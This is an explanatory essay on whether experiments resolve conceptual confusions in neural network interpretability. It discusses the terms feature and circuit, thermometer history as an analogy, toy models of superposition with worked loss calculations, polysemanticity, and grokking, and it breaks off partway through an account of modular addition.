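# The argument that empirical work dissolves confusions about neural network internals

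## What the argument says and how it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. Because engineers design only this procedure, a finished network may translate a letter or write working software without anyone being able to explain how. Researchers try to find out by recording the numbers the network computes as it runs, changing some of them, and observing what happens to the output.

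Progress in understanding neural network internals has been uneven, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the field's basic terms, especially "feature" and "circuit", are confused and that more experiments will not fix them, while others think experiments are what clears up such confusions. The disagreement matters more in practice now that AI agents can run experiments on their own. Nick Cammarata, who worked on early studies of circuits, has called for many agents to do so. They could clear up much of the confusion quickly if experiments do have that effect, but otherwise they will produce many results that nobody knows how to interpret.

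### A transformer in miniature

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of blocks, and every layer adds its output to it. Researchers call the running list at each position the residual stream. Each block has an attention layer, whose attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a block that receives the stream h as:

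h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_out = h′ + MLP(h′)

A model far smaller than any real one might have two numbers in its residual stream and a single neuron in its MLP layer. Given the text "The capital of France is", its stream at the last word might start as (1, 0). An attention head moves information from "France" by adding (0, 2), which makes the stream (1, 2). The neuron sums the two numbers, subtracts 2, and passes on the result if it is positive, which here gives 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. That number is the neuron's activation on this text. People also use "activation" for a whole list of such values, so the stream at one position is an activation too. The neuron multiplies its 1 by a pair of output weights, say (3, −1), and adds the result to the stream, making it (4, 1). If the first number is the score for "Paris" as the next word and the second is the score for "a", the model continues with "Paris".

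If researchers set the neuron's activation to zero in this example, the stream stays at (1, 2) and the model continues with "a" instead. They call this an ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see how its output changes. The head and the neuron together form a circuit, a set of connected parts said to carry out an identifiable computation.

Now suppose a line of computer code brings the stream to (3, 0) just before the neuron acts. The neuron computes 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, the same value as for France. It is a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things, and its activation alone does not distinguish France from code. The second number in the stream does, since it is 2 for France and 0 for code. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the stream, would soon learn this difference. A successful probe shows that the stream contains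 the information, but not that the model uses it.

Something in the model, then, represents France, and researchers usually call it a "feature". Real models have thousands of numbers in the stream, and according to the superposition hypothesis, they represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers look for these directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They also study toy models, which are very small networks built or trained to isolate one phenomenon.

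Some terms name phenomena that researchers have observed. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Kowalska" followed "Anna" earlier in the text, the head raises the score of "Kowalska" when "Anna" appears again. In-context learning happens when a model uses material in the prompt to get better at a task, with no change to its weights. Researchers have measured it in at least two ways. Grokking is a fast rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has memorised its training examples.

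### Unanswered questions and confused ones

Someone can answer "How many neurons fire on this text?" by choosing a threshold and counting. In the miniature model, the answer is one. But nobody can start counting to answer "How many features does this model have?" until they decide what a feature is. If features are the separate numbers in the stream, there are two. If they are directions from which a probe can read a property, there are as many as the properties someone thinks to test. If they are what an SAE finds, the total depends partly on the dictionary size chosen for it. Three people using these definitions could measure correctly and agree on every number in the network, yet still give three answers.

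A question is conceptually confused when its terms are so unsettled that people can't say which result would answer it. A rough test is to list an experiment's possible results before running it and try to say what each would show. This is easy when people simply don't know the answer, but when the question is confused, competent people interpret the same result in opposite ways or can't interpret it at all.

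The published definitions of "feature" suggest the worry is real. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), published two months later, defines them as directions in activation space. A feature is therefore something like "mentions France" in the first paper and something like the direction (0, 1) in the second. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components among the things the word may refer to, and attributes the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement" over the right level of analysis.

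A standard distinction in philosophy helps with part of this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the internal component that does the representing, from its content, the property or thing represented. Researchers can then ask separately which contents a model has learned to represent (for instance, whether it tracks anything about the user) and which vehicles carry them (single neurons, or directions that span many neurons). An experiment may answer one of these questions without answering the other.

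The distinction removes the ambiguity but does not make features countable. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts, and has a causal bearing on, the presence or expression of a concept. This definition is about as careful as any current one, and it states a test. But they warn in the same survey that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures behind refusal. They also allow for concepts that humans have no words for, although they introduce features as representations of human-interpretable concepts. Anyone counting features would still have to decide how finely to divide concepts and whether to include those without names.

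The term "circuit" has a milder form of the same problem. Barez and colleagues describe two lines of research. In one, researchers look for a minimal set of components sufficient to reproduce a behaviour across a whole dataset. In the other, they trace how features interact on one particular input. Researchers in both lines call the result a circuit, so two teams could each find "the circuit" for a task, list different parts, and both be right.

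### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the case for experiments runs as follows.

1. Researchers can copy, measure and alter a neural network at will.
2. A vague term becomes sharp when someone has to build a test that depends on it.
3. Past confusions about the insides of networks went away in this manner.
4. So more experiments will remove the confusions that remain.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about access. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes "a level of access and control that is simply not possible in biological systems". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) makes the same point against people who think interpretability is hopeless. It argues that networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", and that biologists are not discouraged by having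 much less to work with. A neuroscientist who damages an animal's brain cannot rerun the same animal undamaged. Anyone with a network's weights can repeat a run with and without an ablation, changing nothing else.

Access to a network's numbers is not enough to show which of them matter. Sharkey and colleagues, who strongly state the advantage of access, also say that the field's methods need conceptual as well as practical improvement, and that current ways of decomposing networks lack solid theoretical foundations.

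The argument depends more on the claim about tests. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the neuron in the miniature model is "for" France. To run the ablation, they must decide which texts count as being about France and whether to replace the activation with zero or with its average over many texts. They must also decide which change in the output would matter and how large it has to be. Each choice partly defines "for France", and a bad choice often produces a strange result. Sharkey and colleagues describe the general procedure in three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, then validate the description. When validation fails, researchers have to improve either the description or the decomposition. An experiment can change the concepts themselves when it leads to a new decomposition, because researchers then revise what they count as the parts. However,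 a failed test does not show whether to change the description or the decomposition, and a determined researcher can keep patching descriptions for a long time.

Researchers can also build a test for a term without resolving the original confusion about it. Anyone can make "feature" precise by defining it as "entry in this SAE's dictionary", but that may not be the sense of the word that puzzled people. The argument therefore requires that building tests tends to produce definitions that other researchers have reason to adopt. This is a claim about how research goes in practice, and the historical premise is supposed to supply the evidence for it, so most of the argument's strength depends on whether the history is as described.

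The strongest version of the conclusion is that more experiments are enough to dissolve the confusions. Some participants in debates about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) come close to this view. They argue that conceptual work seldom makes progress unless it yields an experiment or a proof, and that the most useful findings tend to begin with someone trying something very simple and getting an unexpected result. But they mostly see thinking and experimenting as one activity, done by the same people.

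Potts describes a more moderate position: at this early stage, gathering evidence messily is more efficient than pausing to derive deeper theories. He presents it as a mild version of the view, held by sceptics of interpretability, that analysis of AI systems is overrated, but the reasoning applies equally well inside the field. Because the position is only about what to do first, someone could hold it without believing that experiments dissolve confusion, and could expect theory to do that later. Potts rejects it, comparing it to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. He thinks AI urgently needs scientific theories, and he wants careful theory and wild exploratory work to continue side by side. The moderate position depends on whether the early, messy evidence turns out to be usable once the theory is developed.

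### The case against

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the classic statement of the opposing view near the end of part II of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He argued that being a "young science" did not excuse psychology's confusion and barrenness. The trouble was that "in psychology there are experimental methods and conceptual confusion". People think the methods give them the means of solving what troubles them, although "problem and method pass one another by". Interpretability researchers often excuse their field's disorder by calling it "pre-paradigmatic", which is close to the excuse Wittgenstein rejected.

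*A misleading parallel* (Majetschak, 2021) explains Wittgenstein's view that grammar misleads people about belief. "I believe in freedom of will" has the same grammatical form as "I beat the stone", so people suppose that believing must be a process inside them, as beating is a process outside. They talk of inner states and processes without deciding what these are, and expect to learn more about them later. Wittgenstein thinks they have already made a mistake by then. Calling belief a process commits them to questions about when it starts and where it is, and no experiment will answer those questions if belief is not a process.

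Part of Wittgenstein's argument applies well to neural networks. "The model has features, and we shall find out more about them" has the form he distrusted. It sounds neutral but already implies separate items that somebody could list and count. Another part does not apply. As Majetschak reports it, the argument is that physicists observe the phenomena they study, while psychologists observe only what their subjects say and do. Interpretability researchers are better placed than psychologists because they can read off every activation, but they have difficulty saying what the activations amount to. Wittgenstein made the same complaint about set theory, with methods of proof in place of experiments, so a critic who follows him cannot assume that mathematics is exempt.

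Williams and colleagues give the modern version of the argument, which is more favourable to experiments. They question the "One True Decomposition", their name for the assumption that a network has a single natural division into parts, independent of anyone's purposes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields more and finer features or fewer and coarser ones depending on the experimenter's choices, an effect known as feature splitting, and researchers lack a principled basis for choosing among the results. People who assume there is a true set of features see this as a defect in the tool and try to build a better one. If there is no such set, the search will never end, and each new SAE will just add another decomposition. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and would expect different decompositions to suit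 different purposes. On that view, researchers should stop asking how many features a network has. Counting features, even in very large experiments, would not have led to that conclusion unless someone had also asked what the count was for.

The proponents' best evidence is a series of studies on introspection in language models. Early studies measured how accurately models reported on themselves, but a model could have inferred its answers from general knowledge about similar systems, without direct access to its internal states. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long pointed out this problem and proposed evaluations to control for it. A later collaboration with interpretability researchers counted a model as having privileged access if it predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then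 inserted a state into a model and asked whether it noticed. In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued that these results show only that a model can notice that something has happened to it, not that it can tell what.

More runs of the early accuracy studies would not have produced the distinction between access and inference, since both predict accurate reports. In this case, experiments could not play the role they have in premise 2. But the later distinction, between noticing an intervention and knowing its content, came from close study of an actual experiment. Williams and colleagues accept that such study matters. They call armchair philosophy of interpretability a possible "non-starter" and cite philosophers who replicate the studies they criticise. They also concede that interpretability papers rarely draw on philosophy. Any conceptual progress in the field has therefore come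 mostly without help from philosophy departments, but it remains open whether the experiments produced it or the experimenters were doing philosophy themselves.

A blunter objection has come up in online arguments among alignment researchers. It concerns questions such as whether something inside a network that resembles a familiar human concept really is that concept, or only resembles it on the cases anyone has checked. The objectors say that people who set out to study such a question empirically end up studying something else, usually something they could already recognise, because that is where the methods give results. Others replied that hardly anybody had tried. Interpretability is a small field with many open questions, so the lack of work on a question is poor evidence that it can't be studied. Someone could, for instance, compare what image models and language models learn. Both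 sides have a point. There is a real danger that researchers will answer a substitute question and get credit for answering the original, but one can check whether this happened in a given case by comparing what they asked with what they measured.

### How thermometers got better

The history of the thermometer shows that measurement can begin while its terms are still vague. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course notes on the book of that name by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, lists more than twenty proposals between about 1600 and 1771 for the fixed points of a temperature scale, including the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water a still hand can endure. A fixed point must always occur at the same temperature, but checking this seems to require a thermometer, and making a thermometer requires fixed points.

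The boiling point of water proved less reliable as a fixed point for thermometers than it first seemed. When the Royal Society appointed a committee to study the problem in 1776, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked water's boiling point, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure explained some of the variation. But the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc had found that water also gets hotter between the first bubbles and a full boil. He suspected that dissolved air was causing bubbles before true boiling began, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out. At normal pressure the purified water boiled at 112.2°C. Later experimenters heated water to 137°C, 178°C and eventually 200°C before it boiled.

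Experiments had made the concept of boiling more confused. The notes list six different things that might be called boiling, from steady bubbling to explosion, and more experiments like De Luc's kept adding temperatures. People kept the fixed point by changing what they measured. Henry Cavendish, the chemist and physicist, recommended exposing the thermometer only to the steam, and in 1842 François Marcet confirmed that the steam stays within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C even when the water below it is above 105°C. Around 1880 John Aitken found that the steam's temperature is steady because of dust in the air. Without dust, steam can cool below the usual point and not condense. Aitken could then define the boiling point in terms of evaporation into an atmosphere of water's own vapour at standard pressure, which nobody could have done in 1700.

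Chang calls the pattern epistemic iteration, "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one". People began with the feeling of hot and cold. They then built thermoscopes, devices that show which of two things is hotter but give no numbers, and trusted them because their readings mostly agreed with sensation. Later, they used thermoscopes to correct sensation. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but a thermoscope shows a single temperature. Numerical thermometers came next. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that all measurement develops through epistemic iteration, and use tests of the sense of smell as their example.

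This is encouraging for the experimental side, since useful measurement began long before anyone had a satisfactory concept of temperature. But repeating measurements has limits. NYU's notes on Chang's second chapter compare thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water that all agree at 0 and at 100. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. More readings would measure this disagreement more precisely, but they wouldn't show which thermometer, if any, is right.

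The comparison between thermometry and neural networks has limits. Thermometry took more than two centuries to develop, and temperature turned out to be a single quantity that different instruments could converge on. Nobody knows whether this is true of features. Early instrument makers could also use the sensation of hot and cold as a rough standard. The closest equivalent in interpretability is probably a model's behaviour, which everyone can observe, and this may be why people find ablations more persuasive than probes.

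### Questions to ask of each case

People can easily retell a scientific success as though the early confusion was always going to lead to the solution. Asking five questions makes it harder to tell the story that way.

1. **Had anyone agreed beforehand what would count as an answer?** If so, the researchers were probably ignorant and not confused, and the case lends no support to the claim that experiments dissolve confusion.

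2. **Did the terms change?** A dissolved confusion should leave a trace in the vocabulary, as when "boiling point" came to depend on vapour and pressure. If people use the old words in the old way afterwards, they may have answered a neighbouring question instead.

3. **Did independent teams converge?** One laboratory can make a term precise by decree. It counts for more when people with different methods, and preferably different expectations, end up applying the term to the same things.

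4. **Did the answer carry over to large models?** Researchers can know everything about a network with a hundred neurons and still have learned mainly about that network. The puzzles that started the dispute mostly concern large language models.

5. **Would more of the same experiments have sufficed?** This is the hardest to judge, because it asks about something that did not happen. One can still look at what came just before the confusion lifted: another run of the usual experiment, or a new kind of experiment, a proof, or a distinction that somebody drew. De Luc could have gone on shaking his flask for another four weeks. Cavendish's suggestion was to take the thermometer out of the water.

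## Toy models built to show one effect: superposition

### Cat faces and car fronts

InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for a common feature by generating images that made the neuron fire strongly. They found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in the images, but no shared property that would explain all three.

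*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) dates the earliest published example of such neurons to 2016, and credits a 2017 article by Olah and others with popularising the idea. But researchers had not agreed on why these neurons form. They also make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

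Olah and colleagues offered a guess, which they called superposition. In one layer of InceptionV1, they had found a neuron that detected only cars. In the next layer, the network spread its car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They reasoned that this saves neurons, and that it does little harm because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. Researchers disputed this reading of the evidence in 2026.

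The question of why such neurons form was confused as well as unanswered. Finding a hundred more neurons like the cat-and-car one would not have settled it, because people who thought networks were simply messy, people who thought neurons were the wrong units to study, and people who believed in superposition would all have expected to find them. *Zoom In* quotes the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow as saying, "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

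### A network with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stopped looking at photographs and built a network for which they already knew the features. Its input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is a feature because the researchers say so. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers and then restore them:

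h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the hidden space. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. The bias b adds a constant to each output. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error on each feature multiplied by that feature's importance Iᵢ and added up:

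L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance stands for how much a feature helps with a task. A network that classifies dog breeds gains a lot from detecting floppy ears and very little from detecting lampposts.

Mathematicians already know that without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. The experiment could therefore have counted against the superposition hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues point out that people could comfortably dismiss the hypothesis if networks could not store more than m features.

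The networks could store more features than they had dimensions when the data was sparse. With five features and two hidden dimensions, a network trained on dense data gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. In a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only when the data became very sparse. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the main results without using Anthropic's code.

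### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that shows why sharing helps has two features, "cat" and "car", and a single hidden number. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and when present, its value is uniform between 0 and 1. The features are equally important, and the biases are zero.

Suppose the network stores only cat, with W = (1, 0). It restores cat perfectly and always outputs zero for car. The average square of a uniform value is 1/3, and car is present with probability p, so the expected loss is p/3.

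Now suppose the model stores both features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). The hidden number h is cat minus car, and the outputs are ReLU(h) for cat and ReLU(−h) for car. If cat is 0.8 and car is absent, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If car is 0.6 and cat is absent, h is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6. Both results are exactly right. Errors arise only when both features are present, and each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. With cat at 0.8 and car at 0.6, for example, h is 0.2, the outputs are 0.2 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.6. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

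Without the ReLU, the same weights perform badly. If cat is 0.8 and car is absent, the output for car is −0.8. Every feature that is present therefore causes an error on the other one, and the loss is 2p/3. The ReLU sets these negative outputs to zero.

| Arrangement | W | Expected loss | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | (1, 0) | p/3 | 0.0333 | 0.3000 |
| Opposite directions | (1, −1) | p²/3 | 0.0033 | 0.2700 |
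| Opposite directions, no ReLU | (1, −1) | 2p/3 | 0.0667 | 0.6000 |
| Same direction | (0.71, 0.71) | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.0308 | 0.0975 |

Importance changes the comparison. If the loss multiplies errors on car by I, storing only cat costs Ip/3 and sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is then cheaper when

p < 2I/(1 + I).

If the car feature is one tenth as important as cat, the threshold for p is about 0.18. Above that, the network does better if it drops car than if it lets car interfere with cat. If car is more important than cat, the alternative to sharing is storing car alone, and sharing is better when p is below 2/(1 + I).

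These comparisons use fixed weights, but training can produce others. A network that drops car can set its output for car to the average value, p/2, and reduce the loss from p/3 to p/3 − p²/4. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the two-feature case exactly for zero biases. The best weights often differed from the simple ones. When features were common and both important, he found a solution nobody had considered, in which cat and car point in the same direction with a weight of about 0.71 each. The network then outputs the average of the two for both. The last row of the table gives the loss for this solution, which is lower than that of opposite directions when p exceeds 4/7. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could happen with uncorrelated features. They had trained networks on this case, but learned of the solution from McGrath's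 calculation.

### Sudden changes and regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues mapped when a network makes two features share a dimension by training ten two-feature networks at each of many settings. They varied the extra feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the features' frequency from always present to present 1% of the time. The map has regions where the network drops the extra feature, makes it share a dimension, or gives it a dimension of its own. They also calculated the loss of each fixed solution and drew a second map of which one has the lowest loss at each setting. The two maps largely agree.

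The calculation explains why the boundaries are often sharp. In the example where car is a tenth as important as cat, the two loss curves cross near p = 0.18, and the fixed solution with the lower loss jumps directly from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call such a jump a phase change, by analogy with freezing water. But McGrath's exact solution shows that in part of the map, the best weights change smoothly from one arrangement to another.

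Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found the same three outcomes using a different method. Their toy network has to compute a weighted sum of squares with too few neurons, a task simple enough to solve on paper. They treat each feature as using some fraction of a dimension, which they call its capacity, and ask where a little more capacity would reduce the loss most. The best allocation spreads capacity over several features when extra capacity brings diminishing returns, and gives each feature a full dimension or none when it brings increasing returns. Sparse inputs produce diminishing returns. In this model, features share dimensions only if the inputs' kurtosis, a measure of how much a quantity is concentrated in rare large values, exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve.

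The most striking results came from networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's direction, which is near 1 for a stored feature and near 0 for a dropped one. The denominator adds up the squared projections of all the features' directions, including the feature's own, onto Ŵᵢ, which is Wᵢ scaled to length one. For two features in opposite directions, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

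Elhage and colleagues found that the number of dimensions per feature, which could have fallen anywhere between 0 and 1, clustered at a few fractions. These were 3/4 (tetrahedra, with four features in three dimensions), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, with eight features in three dimensions). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons would spread out on a sphere. The researchers thought the pattern might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly a quirk of their model, but the argument about real networks doesn't depend on finding these shapes there.

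When two features never occurred together, the network tended to store them in opposite directions, and when two features always occurred together, it kept them perpendicular if it had room. This result fits the earlier guess about cars and dogs.

However, the basic toy network has no neurons of the kind that made the cat-and-car case puzzling. Rotating its hidden space and adjusting the weights to match gives a network that behaves identically, so no single hidden number has a special role. Elhage and colleagues had to add a ReLU to the hidden layer to give individual neurons a special role. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron handled one feature when features were present at least half the time. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons, and every neuron was polysemantic. The researchers trained 1,000 networks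 for each of these results and showed the one with the lowest loss, though they report that typical networks often looked similar. Other networks computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, so features can share neurons during some computation, within limits that mathematicians later worked out.

### What the model made definite, and what it assumed

In 2020, "superposition" was a name for something a network might be doing when it stored a car feature in neurons that also detect dogs. Two years later, researchers could use a toy model to calculate whether having features share dimensions lowers the loss, given each feature's probability of being active (p) and its importance (I). They also had separate terms for how a neuron responds ("polysemantic") and how feature directions fit into a space ("superposition"), so they could ask whether one causes the other.

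The new concept still needed refining. Elhage and colleagues' formal criterion for superposition is that the matrix WᵀW has no inverse. Taken literally, this criterion also covers a network that stores cat and drops car. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the features' directions overlap and that a decoder of a stated type can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The type of decoder matters even for two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all the variation in both, while any linear decoder misses at least half the variation in each, which is no better overall than keeping one feature and losing the other.

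It helped to run a new kind of experiment on a system with a known answer and to check it with simple calculations. More pictures of InceptionV1's neurons would not have led to the same results. This example supports the claim that people sharpen a vague term when they have to build something that depends on it, but it gives much less support to the claim that more experiments are enough.

The toy model also leaves the word "feature" as unclear as before. Elhage and colleagues generated the data on the assumption that features are sparse, outnumber the dimensions, and differ in importance. Training a network on such data can show how it would store "cat" and "car", but not that "cat" was a poor way to divide up the world, because "cat" is one of the numbers the network receives. The researchers consider three definitions of a feature and lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large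 network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admit is slightly circular. They thought it important not to settle on a definition too early, and they could wait because the toy model works under any definition that supplies a list of sparse numbers.

In 2022, the evidence that real networks work like this was mostly that they resembled the toy models. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where the features it detects are presumably rarer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), members of the same team still listed as an open question whether they could find evidence for a "strong superposition hypothesis" or whether features were "just a pragmatically useful abstraction". They also invited outsiders to build toy models of realistic tasks in which the network learns *not* to use superposition. The request was sensible because a model built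 to show an effect can establish that the effect is possible, but people need rival models to judge whether it is the best explanation.

Researchers in the field have continued to use toy models productively. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used one to study connections that seem to link two features only because the features' directions overlap. They consider these connections a central obstacle to describing circuits that hold across all inputs.

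### Polysemantic neurons without crowding

Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but so do other mechanisms, and researchers found several of them in networks with plenty of room.

Rotation is the simplest way for a neuron to respond to several features without superposition. If a network with two neurons represents two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the features do not interfere because the directions are perpendicular, yet each neuron's value depends on both features. Scherlis and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2022 and set it aside. Shi and colleagues see it as a reason to define superposition by directions, without reference to neurons.

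Lecomte and colleagues found that the training process can cause polysemanticity, an effect now known as incidental polysemanticity. Training starts from random weights, so two features may by chance begin with their strongest links to the same neuron. If ten features each picked one of a hundred neurons at random, the chance that at least two would share a neuron would be about 37%. A penalty that favours sparse activations, or noise in the hidden layer, then pushes each feature to concentrate on one neuron, and both settle on the one they started with. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) both cite this work as showing that polysemantic neurons can form even when the network has enough capacity for every feature.

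Anthropic's 2024 notes describe a stranger case, from a one-layer language model altered and trained to keep very few neurons active at once. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy". No other neuron helped distinguish the two, so the difference lay only in how strongly this one fired. The model predicted words such as "was" and "had" after weak firing, and "acy" after strong firing. The neuron is polysemantic, but its two meanings lie along the same direction, so a search for overlapping directions would miss them.

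*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* points out that earlier studies had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may seem to mix two concepts when it actually tracks the word "bank".

These findings weaken the inference from the 2020 puzzle to superposition. Elhage and colleagues' best evidence that real networks resemble their toy model was that both contain polysemantic neurons in roughly the expected places. If such neurons can also form in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own, then a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is only weak evidence that the network had too few. Toy models produced both the original explanation and this difficulty with it. Before 2022, nobody could have said clearly what it would mean for a neuron to be polysemantic *without* superposition.

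### A prediction about large models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy model to study why a language model's average prediction error, or loss, falls along a regular curve called a power law as the model gets larger, which researchers disagree about. Liu and colleagues gave the toy network features of unequal frequency and used weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, to control how much the features shared dimensions. Negative weight decay instead pushes each feature's vector towards length one, so the network stores nearly all the features.

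When few features shared dimensions, the network kept only the most frequent ones, and its loss came from those it dropped. The rate at which the loss fell with width m then depended on the distribution of feature frequencies, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. When the network stored nearly all the features, the loss came from overlaps between their directions. The squared overlap between two of many directions in m dimensions is typically about 1/m, so the loss fell roughly as 1/m over a wide range of frequency distributions.

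Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated part of the loss as a constant that reflects the unpredictability of text, and fitted the rest as a power of 1/m. The toy model predicts a power of 1, and they found 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models.

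This is better evidence than resemblance, because the toy model yields a number that measurements on real models could have contradicted. But the link between the toy model and real models is looser than the matching numbers make it appear. Liu and colleagues applied the toy model by treating every token in the vocabulary as a feature and looking at a real model's final layer, which assigns each token a direction. More than fifty thousand tokens have to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions, so their directions must overlap, whether or not any neuron responds to both cats and cars. Directions chosen at random would also have squared overlaps averaging 1/m, so that pattern alone does not show that training arranged the tokens' directions carefully.

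The toy model also leaves out the transformer layers. Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from those layers shrinks at a similar rate, and they acknowledge that they have not solved even the toy model rigorously. A more direct test would be to change the amount of superposition in a language model and measure its loss. Liu and colleagues cite nGPT, an architecture that fixes the length of its weight vectors and trains faster, as a sign that encouraging superposition helps. But nGPT also fixes the length of its hidden activations, so the faster training may have another cause.

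## Small trained networks taken apart completely: modular addition and Othello

In the toy models of superposition, researchers chose the features before training. Finding out which features a network uses after training it on a task is harder. Several groups have tried this with networks small enough to run on every possible input, or with networks trained on a game whose state the researchers could always check.

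### Grokking

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 5 is 3 modulo 12. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of a table of such sums, or of another operation's results, and tested them on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3.

The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half it showed almost no improvement until step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right.

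Practitioners were used to small improvements late in training, but not to a rise from chance to near perfection. The accuracy curves did not show what had changed in between, since two different explanations predict the same curve. One early proposal was that the network wandered at random among solutions that fit the training data equally well until it found a general one. The other possibility was that it had been building the general solution all along.

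Power and colleagues ran many more experiments of the same kind and found regularities. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table for one operation, removing a further 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes they tried. These experiments did not show what was happening inside the network.

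### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm from the weights. Their main network, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, added two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It computes the answer in four steps.

1. It turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and does the same with b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency. This places each number at a point on a circle.

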